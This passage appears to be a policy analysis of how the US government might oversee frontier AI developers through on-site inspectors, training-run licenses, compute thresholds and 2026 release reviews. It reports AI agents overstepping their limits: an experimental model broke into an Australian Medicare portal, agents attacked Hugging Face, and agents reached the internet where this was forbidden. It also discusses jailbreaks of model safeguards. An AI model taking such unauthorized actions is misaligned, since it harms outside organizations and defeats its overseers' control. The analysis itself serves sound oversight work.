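Anthropic's framework offers a fairly good way to tell the public about a model's risks, such as its ability to help with cyberattacks, without revealing its weights. Companies could remove trade secrets and security details from public reports only as far as necessary, and would have to note what kind of information they removed. Independent evaluators would see the full risk reports and the most capable models, then publish their own view, including whether the redactions were justified. Employees could report concerns to the agency, and companies could not use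 contracts to stop them.

The reply is weaker for algorithmic secrets. To judge whether a model is safe, evaluators may need to know how the company trained it, and a company that fears losing its methods in a casual conversation has good reason to keep visitors out. Reports of stolen weights would also be exempt from public records laws, so people might never hear of a theft. OpenAI did let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, publish their own reports on the July incident. But that attack had reached another company's systems, where outsiders could see its effects. They would have had much less to find if the failure had stayed inside OpenAI.

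## Government staff and inspectors inside AI companies

Anthropic's reporting rule would leave each company to notice its own incidents and judge whether they qualified for reporting. A government official working inside the company could look at the records directly. No AI company has publicly acknowledged hosting such an official. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, but as a private citizen.

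American officials mainly see models shortly before release, in the voluntary review that the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes. They learn little from it about the months of training and internal use beforehand. Outside researchers sometimes see more, but only by invitation. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore did not cover June, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare website.

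### From occasional visits to control of the executives

A government can put its own people inside a company in several ways, or collect data from the company's systems without sending anyone.

| Arrangement | What the official sees | What the official can stop | Whom the official reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic inspection | Records and staff during the visit | Nothing directly | The inspecting agency |
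| Live data feed | Whatever the feed measures, such as computing use | Nothing directly | The agency, from outside the company |
| Permanent liaison | Daily work, meetings and internal records | Nothing directly, but the agency hears at once | The agency |
| Seat on a management committee | Plans before the company acts on them | Decisions that need the official's consent | The department that sent the official |
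| Board appointment | Board papers and major plans | Only what a majority of directors opposes | Nobody formally, since directors serve the company |
| Control of executive posts | Everything the executives see | Almost anything the company does | The agency that appoints the executives |

A live feed runs day and night, but a liaison can notice and ask about things the feed wasn't designed to measure, such as why an engineer looks worried. Board members rank higher than liaisons but usually know less about daily work. A government appointee on an AI company's board would probably hear about a planned release, but not about what one agent did during training. Until 2008, the US president could appoint five of the 18 directors of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, and these appointees had the same duty to the company as the directors elected by shareholders.

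### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978, and each plant now has at least two. In 2022 the NRC counted about 150, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Inspectors at the plants read the control room's logbook, watch operators at work, observe tests and repairs of important equipment, and check that the plant has fixed earlier problems. Employees can also bring them safety concerns in confidence.

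Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules require a nuclear plant to give the agency's inspector an office where nobody can watch or overhear them. The plant must also give the inspector "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees. The inspector doesn't run the plant. They normally raise a problem with the operators first and also tell NRC managers. The agency then decides whether to take enforcement action, and it can order a reactor to shut down.

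Candidates have to pass an examination before a board of at least three people, and inspectors retrain every three years on their type of reactor. They must disclose earlier relationships with plant staff and leave after seven years, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

The NRC is now reducing these inspections. Changes it approved in March 2026, together with other recent and proposed ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Each plant keeps its two residents, but inspectors will do some checks remotely. The agency also eliminated five of the residents' inspection procedures, which had found few problems, and moved their most important parts into other procedures, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions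 to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC justifies the cuts with 25 years of data on reactor safety, and nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten away the steel. The hole was about four by five inches across and six inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and it reached the thin stainless steel liner, which was all that still held back the pressurized water.

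An NRC team found that evidence of the corrosion had existed since at least 1998. Boric acid and fine particles of corroded metal had clogged filters, and acid deposits had built up on the air coolers, according to a booklet hosted by Argonne National Laboratory. During a refueling shutdown in 2000, the resident inspector was shown rust and boric acid on the vessel head, according to Congress's audit agency, GAO (2004), and the plant then ran for almost two more years.

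According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. The task force found that the NRC and the industry had not followed up properly on experience at other plants, that the owner had not given safety problems enough attention, and that the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. Inspectors had little reason to expect such damage, since only two similar cases had occurred before, both in 1987.

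NRC headquarters had a late chance to find the hole when it prepared an order to shut the plant for an inspection at the end of 2001, but it let the reactor run until February. *Davis-Besse* (2003), a presentation by the antinuclear group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, criticized that decision. The NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft report did not give a balanced account of the agency's actions, but the NRC also said its senior managers had endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations.

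The inspector at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had access, but no one both recognized what the rust meant and had the authority to insist on a closer look.

### Examiners in large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. In January 2026 it had 3,138 employees, of whom about 2,070 (66 percent) were bank examiners, according to Treasury OIG (2026). It keeps examination teams permanently on site at banks with $100 billion or more in assets, as PolicyRisk notes. These teams can be much larger than the NRC's. In 2012 about 65 OCC examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase.

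Examiners may inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find a weakness, they can issue a "Matter Requiring Attention" specifying what the bank must correct. For serious problems, the OCC can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. Since October 2025, a separate unit has supervised the largest banks, and its head reports directly to the comptroller (OCC 2025). The agency has also revised its procedures to focus on the most significant risks, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*.

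The 65 examiners at JPMorgan did not prevent traders in its London office from losing about $6 billion in 2012. The bank had left data on those trades out of its regular reports to the OCC. AI inspectors would face a similar problem if they relied on the company's own summaries, so they would need access to the underlying logs.

### The takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and its competitor Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them. In 2008 they owned or guaranteed about half of American mortgages. That July their regulator said both had adequate capital. In September its successor, the new Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), put them into conservatorship, an arrangement in which a public body runs a troubled company.

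The Federal Housing Finance Agency took over the powers of the directors, officers and shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and replaced both chief executives. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion. In return, it received senior preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9 percent of the common stock. Private investors kept their shares but no longer had a vote in how the companies were run. Officials presented the conservatorship as temporary, but it was still in force in 2025.

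This is close to total nationalization, and it would be hard to repeat with an AI company. The two boards consented because their companies were near collapse and needed federal money. A prosperous AI company doesn't need it. A statute also let the FHFA act as conservator and barred courts from restraining it in that role. In 2021 the Supreme Court read the statute as allowing the agency to put the public's interests ahead of the companies'. No law gives any agency such power over an AI developer.

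### What an AI inspector would need

Congress could adopt the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on inspectors' offices and access almost unchanged, but it would have to specify which digital records an inspector may search.

An inspector would use training logs to see which runs were in progress, what systems the agents could reach and what the company's monitors had flagged. The inspector should also see evaluation results as they arrive, including failed and abandoned tests, because a company can choose which results go into a public report. The company would keep a current register of every model its staff used internally, with each model's permissions and safeguards. The inspector should be able to read incident records from the first entry, before managers decide whether a problem is serious.

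Like a resident inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an AI inspector would warn the company and call an agency official, who could use whatever legal powers Congress had granted. The inspector could not halt a training run alone. The agency should preferably not be a major customer for the models, because a customer might want them delivered quickly.

A few government inspectors could not read all of a frontier AI company's records themselves. OpenAI is reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents. If the records were all plain English text, one person reading without sleep would need about 66 million years to finish them, according to IT之家's *旗下智能体频繁闯祸，OpenAI每天要烧掉超50万美元来调查* (2026). OpenAI uses AI to search the records, and inspectors would have to do the same, preferably with software that the company had not chosen for them.

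### What an inspector could have known about the Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model for internal use that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The company asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it gained unauthorized access to the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the health insurance program. The model ran commands and retrieved internal files, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson 2026). The company found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

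The Australian government first heard about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of earlier runs. On September 10 the company emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

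The table compares these events with what an inspector could have known, given the access described above.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the inspector could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet where the company had forbidden it | The team's observation, if someone had recorded it |
| June 18 | An agent breaches the Medicare portal | Probably nothing |
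| After July 21 | OpenAI reviews earlier training and testing | That the review was under way |
| By August 12 | OpenAI documents the breach | The breach itself |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | Nothing new |

The inspector would probably have learned of the breach about four weeks before the email, and could have made sure the news reached a security agency instead of a public inbox. The first eight of the twelve weeks would still have passed without a warning, because OpenAI did not yet know about the breach. An American inspector would also have reported to an American agency, so Australia would have depended on Washington to pass on the warning.

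The late May observation was the best chance to act earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. As at Davis-Besse, people had seen part of the problem, but nobody had connected the evidence. An inspector who had heard about it might have asked what other agents were doing online. An alarm for forbidden connections might still have missed the Medicare breach, because the agent's task seems to have required internet access. Software would have had to detect that the agent was misusing a permitted connection.

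Access to incident records helps inspectors only if employees record the incidents. In September, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

An inspector could also have checked OpenAI's account. The September 10 email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI has since reported at least one case much faster. On September 29 it discovered that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June, and it told the state after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*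 (2026) reported that the company had alerted more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by early October.

### Expertise, pay and secrets

An agency needs at least five people working 40 hours a week to staff one desk around the clock, allowing for holidays and illness. One desk at each of five companies would therefore require 25 inspectors. If each cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $10 million, which is CAISI's entire budget. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's review of its records costs more than $500,000 a day, which adds up to $10 million in less than three weeks.

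Suitable inspectors are scarce. The NRC can recruit from the Navy's nuclear program, but most people who understand frontier training runs work for the companies an AI inspectorate would oversee. The main federal pay scale ends just below $200,000, while leading AI researchers can earn millions. Congress lets the OCC set its own salaries and fund itself through fees on banks, and the NRC charges plants for inspections. AI companies could pay similar fees. Higher pay would not solve the problem entirely. Even the NRC monitors whether it can attract and keep enough resident inspectors, as its *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024) explains.

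Some inspectors would need security clearances to see the results of the NSA's classified tests. The agency could clear one or two people on each team and let the others work with the company's records.

Trade secrets are harder to protect. A federal employee who discloses them illegally can go to prison for up to a year, but an inspector who moves to another company will still know the first company's unpublished training methods. The agency could assign each inspector to a single company, keep the logs on that company's machines and require a waiting period before the inspector worked for a competitor. These rules would make it harder to notice the same warning sign at two companies, so someone at the agency would still have to compare findings across companies and would know the whole industry's secrets.

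## Licensing large training runs

Under a licensing system, an AI company would need government permission before it started or continued a large training run. The government could then forbid a dangerous run, whereas an inspector inside the company could only watch it. No US law requires a training license.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that a rule that applies only when a company releases a model may come too late. Someone may steal or leak the weights before release. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. A company may also use a model internally for months, or never release it and sell only what it helps to invent. And a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging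 Face in July 2026. More than a thousand agents took part, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The drawback of licensing before training is that officials can't test the model. They can judge only the company's plans, security and record. Anderljung and colleagues point to two American precedents for this kind of control, in which the government limits the risks of research without knowing how it will turn out. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and they fly under restrictions. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, screen the people who handle them and accept inspections.

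Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a development license could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new run. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI work, and that it might be excessive for the models of 2023.

### From application to revocation

*Certified Safe* (2024) gives a much more detailed design, based on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. It describes a hypothetical "Federal AI Administration" inside the Department of Energy.

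A company first reports how much computing it plans to use for a training run. It can normally go ahead if the run uses fewer than 10²⁶ operations, although the agency may choose to review a run slightly below that threshold or one with an unusual design. Above the threshold, the company must apply for a training authorization. The application covers the model, training data, planned uses, timetable, safety measures and data center security. The company must also predict how well the model will perform at several points during training.

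A board of agency officials and independent experts checks the application. It examines the predictions most closely, because they determine how much security the run needs. Companies have good reason to predict accurately, since overestimating means paying for unnecessary protection and underestimating risks a pause later.

During the run, the company saves copies of the model at agreed checkpoints and tests them. If a result falls outside the predicted range, the company must revise its forecasts and may have to tighten security. In extreme cases the board can pause the run. It might do so if the model already matched the best existing systems a third of the way through and was likely to improve much further.

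Meanwhile, the agency and the company write a list of requirements that the finished model must meet before release. Aviation rules can be exact. For example, a twin-engine airplane that has reached 400 feet after takeoff must still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a model may deceive its users, and *Certified Safe* lists writing complete requirements among the problems that still need significant work.

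After training, the company runs the agreed tests and the agency repeats some of them, preferably without saying in advance which ones. These checks matter because companies can cheat on tests. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned this in 2015 when an employee defied instructions and told them. An AI company could similarly submit one model for testing and use another.

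The training authorization covers a single run. For the later approval for release, *Certified Safe* would have the agency rely on repeated tests, incident reports and inspections rather than regular renewal, because the technology changes so quickly. The agency could fine the company or suspend or revoke its approval. A license for a whole company, like the one Cheng and Katzke describe, needs renewal more, since the company's staff, security and projects change from year to year.

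Revoking the license would make it illegal to offer the model, but the company would still have the weights and might keep using them in secret. *Certified Safe* describes hidden internal use as a serious unsolved problem. It treats secret training as a lesser concern because training is much harder to hide.

### Counting operations

Most proposals use a compute threshold to decide which runs need a license. This is a number of arithmetic operations above which the rules apply, and its great advantage is that a company can estimate the number before it starts training. The usual estimate is

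C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token) and D is the number of tokens in the training material. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

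C = 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

This model would need a license if the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, as in Anthropic's proposed framework, but not if it were 10²⁶, as in Biden's order. The company would have to train the model on about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶.

The formula covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite estimates that later training used 10 to 20 percent of total training compute. On those figures, the total in the example would rise to between 2 and 2.25 × 10²⁵. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count failed experiments, work repeated after a crash, and the computing used to generate artificial training data. A company close to the threshold could try to arrange its work to stay below it.

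Training compute has also become a poorer guide to a model's ability. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and coding because it had been trained to reason before answering. Such a model does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer, which adds nothing to its training compute.

Better algorithms can also bring the compute needed for a capable model below the threshold. *Certified Safe* suggested in 2024 that algorithms were improving about as fast as training compute was growing, which was more than fourfold a year. At a more cautious rate of threefold a year, the compute needed to match the example model would fall below 10²⁵ operations in about six months and reach 6 × 10²⁴ after a year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

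Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, because they bring more developers above a fixed threshold, including some who are far behind the frontier. The agency could keep adjusting the threshold, but no single number would fix both problems. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would better match what officials care about, but they cannot measure a model's abilities before it is trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that it would discourage companies from looking for those abilities. Compute is probably good enough for choosing which runs to examine more closely, as long as nobody assumes that runs below the threshold are safe.

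### Checking through cloud providers

Heim and colleagues would have companies that rent out computing power do much of the work of finding unlicensed runs. Governments similarly require airlines to check passengers' identities and stop some of them from boarding. A cloud provider can tell from its bills and basic hardware data how many chips a customer used and for how long, and it can probably also distinguish a training run from everyday use of a finished model. It could then ask for a license and cut off a customer who didn't have one.

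If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips would finish the example run in about 52 days, and a provider would almost certainly recognize that as a large project. But if the company split the training equally between two providers, each would see only 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. The agency would therefore have to combine records from different providers.

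A provider cannot tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a required safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. For now, a provider could enforce a limit on the size of a run but not most of the other conditions in a license.

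Some of the largest developers own their data centers or have close partnerships with a provider, so a company like Google would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company supplies to its own researchers, but the agency would still need its own inspectors to confirm the reports. Records of chip purchases and electricity use could help them.

### A run, a model or a company

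A license can apply to one training run, one model or a whole company.

| License for | Possible trigger | Main advantage | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | Planned computing | Officials can act before the model exists | A capable model that needs little computing |
| A model | Computing used, or test results | Officials can test the finished product | Theft or internal use before approval |
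| A company | Yearly spending on AI research | The rules cover everything the company does | A small developer with a cheap, dangerous method |

Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should start with the company. Their sample rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for broadly capable AI. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky if something goes wrong inside the bank. Approving products one at a time makes more sense for drugs, because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous.

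Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold, or combine a powerful agent with a weaker model that knows a lot about pathogens. A rule that applies to companies can deal with all of these risks. It would also need less frequent revision, because the list of companies that spend heavily on AI changes more slowly than the technology.

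Ball and Ramakrishnan make a case for which developers the rules should cover, but they leave open how strict the rules should be and do not propose a license. A government that wanted licenses could combine two of the approaches by requiring a renewable company license for security and general procedures, and separate permission for each exceptionally large run. The company license would cover internal use and secrets, and officials would have to study only a few runs a year in detail. Neither requirement would cover a small developer with a very efficient method.

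### Bills in Congress

Licensing had influential supporters in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate he supported it, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a proposed framework for AI law. Congress has passed no licensing law since, and Trump's June 2026 order ruled out using the government's voluntary reviews to create mandatory licensing.

Hawley and Blumenthal's later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is milder than their framework. A developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require the system to pass the tests, so a developer could release it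 even after bad results. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so it would not stop internal use.

The bill could still lead to licensing. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan that recommends licensing requirements, among other measures. The program would also prepare options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The secretary could change the 10²⁶ threshold only if Congress passed a joint resolution, which would probably be too slow to keep up with better algorithms.

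The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no later action. A draft Senate bill on Senator Marsha Blackburn's website includes a title whose section headings match this bill's, so the program might return as part of a broader package.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled on September 23, 2026, would permanently forbid superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with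 "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans, modifying their own functions or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Penalties could reach 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The act's definition of superintelligence is a serious weakness. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines it to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Companies already sell models that arguably meet this description. A court might have to decide whether the act banned existing products or only far more capable systems.

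The bill has not become law. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. In March, Sanders had already drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would limit training indirectly by halting construction of new data centers until Congress enacted AI safeguards. Companies could still train models in their existing data centers.

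### Objections to training licenses

Licenses could protect the companies that already lead the field, as Thierer warns. Anderljung and colleagues, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, admitted that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and suggested subsidies for smaller developers. *Certified Safe* treats this as a fairly minor problem, partly because a high threshold exempts most small firms. Such a threshold would exempt a startup that builds a medical chatbot, but not one that wants to compete with OpenAI. If an application cost $20 million to prepare, it would add 2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion run but 20 percent to the cost of a newcomer's $100 million run. Subsidies could cover the difference, but they would not prevent delays if the agency worked slowly.

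Political abuse is a greater danger. Judge Lin found that the government had used a procurement law to punish Anthropic for public criticism, and the power to pause training would be a more effective way to punish a company. If a run used 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a 30-day pause would waste $144 million unless the company found other work for the chips. An official could easily present such a pause as caution, since few outsiders would know enough about the run to object. The *Certified Safe* board could stop a run largely at its own discretion. A licensing law may need short deadlines and prompt court review to survive a First Amendment challenge, and these would also limit such abuse.

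Companies might also move their training abroad. Heim and colleagues accept that checks by cloud providers will work only if many countries adopt them. The United States could reduce the problem by licensing American companies wherever they train and by controlling chip exports, but it could not require a Chinese developer to apply for a license. Casar said that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, and his bill directs the government to seek such an agreement. The objection is stronger against a long pause than against a license if officials can review the application while the company prepares its run.

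Open-weight models make licensing both more useful and easier to evade. Officials cannot recall published weights by revoking a license, so they have to act during training or before release. But Americans can download models that foreign companies trained without a license, and adapting one takes far less computing than building it. To close this gap, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the bill's threshold. That might work against a large cloud company that offered a modified Chinese model to customers, but it would be very hard to enforce against someone who ran the model on a private server.

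## Federal review of model releases in the United States in 2026

Congress has passed no licensing law for AI, yet in June 2026 Anthropic took two models offline because of a government letter, and OpenAI limited a launch because officials asked it to. The Trump administration says companies take part in its reviews voluntarily. Its critics, including one of its former advisers, say it has created a licensing system without admitting it.

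### CAISI's agreements and the Mythos preview

The reviews grew out of voluntary testing. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. New agreements in May 2026 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They let CAISI test models but gave it no power to stop a launch. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

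In April, Anthropic alarmed officials in Washington by announcing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems by itself. The company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, so it chose to give the model only to about 50 organizations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their software. When Anthropic proposed adding another 70, the White House objected, citing national security and doubting that the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

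### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after it had invited top AI executives, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Officials disagreed about how restrictive and how mandatory the testing should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

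Trump signed a nearly identical version on June 2, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and cyberdefense, and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models.

The NSA's director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before deciding whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may have to ask whether a particular model is covered. The definition considers only cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

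Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the company's secrets. It can also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who will use the model early, mainly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. If a company wanted selected banks and hospitals to have its model on October 1 and the public to have it on November 1, it could give the government access from September 1. The order sets no rule for the time between the two releases, so officials who wanted a longer gap would have to ask for one.

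Critics and officials both cite the final clause of Section 3, which states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's export controls. It also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not rely on the clause to sue if officials treated the review as compulsory.

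The order invokes no statute, and Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt to turn it into a permit system. But courts have little to block when a company agrees to an official's request.

The Congressional Research Service saw other weaknesses. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition might leave out dangerous models, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Government systems holding sensitive details of several companies' models would also be an attractive target for hackers.

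### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, less than three months after it had judged Mythos too dangerous for general use. Fable had the same underlying abilities as a more restricted model, Mythos 5, but its safeguards stopped ordinary users from getting help with hacking infrastructure or with sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

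The Commerce Department's letter barring foreign nationals from both models arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both for everyone and kept its other models available. Greenberg Traurig called the letter the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The legal basis for applying such controls to a hosted model is doubtful.

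Officials feared that someone could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards against misuse. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, the letter reportedly came after Amazon told the administration about such a method, and the White House worried about China's access to the models. The administration also cited possible misuse by military or intelligence agencies in Russia and other countries, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

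Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only spoken evidence of one narrow bypass. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, known flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass.

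The company also argued that the government was applying an impossible standard. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually, so it tried to keep any bypass narrow or hard to find and to detect its use quickly. It said that if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall, nearly every new model from every developer would have to stay off the market.

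OpenAI has since made a similar point about its own models, writing that no single safeguard is enough against a determined attacker. But officials could reasonably have treated even a narrow bypass of Fable's safeguards as a warning, since the underlying model was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. The officials did not publish their evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had found a serious danger.

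Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create a transparent and fair process for doing so. The company had complied with the voluntary system by letting officials test Fable before launch, but still had to withdraw it three days after release.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Mythos had weaker safeguards than Fable but came back first, presumably because a list of approved American users reassured officials more than Fable's safeguards did.

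The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, ending a 19-day shutdown. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter that Reuters saw and Sobhan summarized. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

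Anthropic said it would give federal testers its frontier models before release and assign research staff to work on the government's concerns. It also planned to develop a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale could address the original dispute by giving officials and companies a way to agree on whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify a recall.

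Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If that is accurate, officials used their legal powers only after the company refused, and other developers would have learned that refusing such a request could lead to compulsion. Some European lawmakers described the US government's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for the European Union to build its own AI.

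### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the Fable shutdown. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to limit the launch to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke with Altman on June 24 and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

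OpenAI complied two days later. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said it was starting with trusted partners at the government's request. It said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, but called the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a broad launch within weeks. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials customers' names and the government gave feedback.

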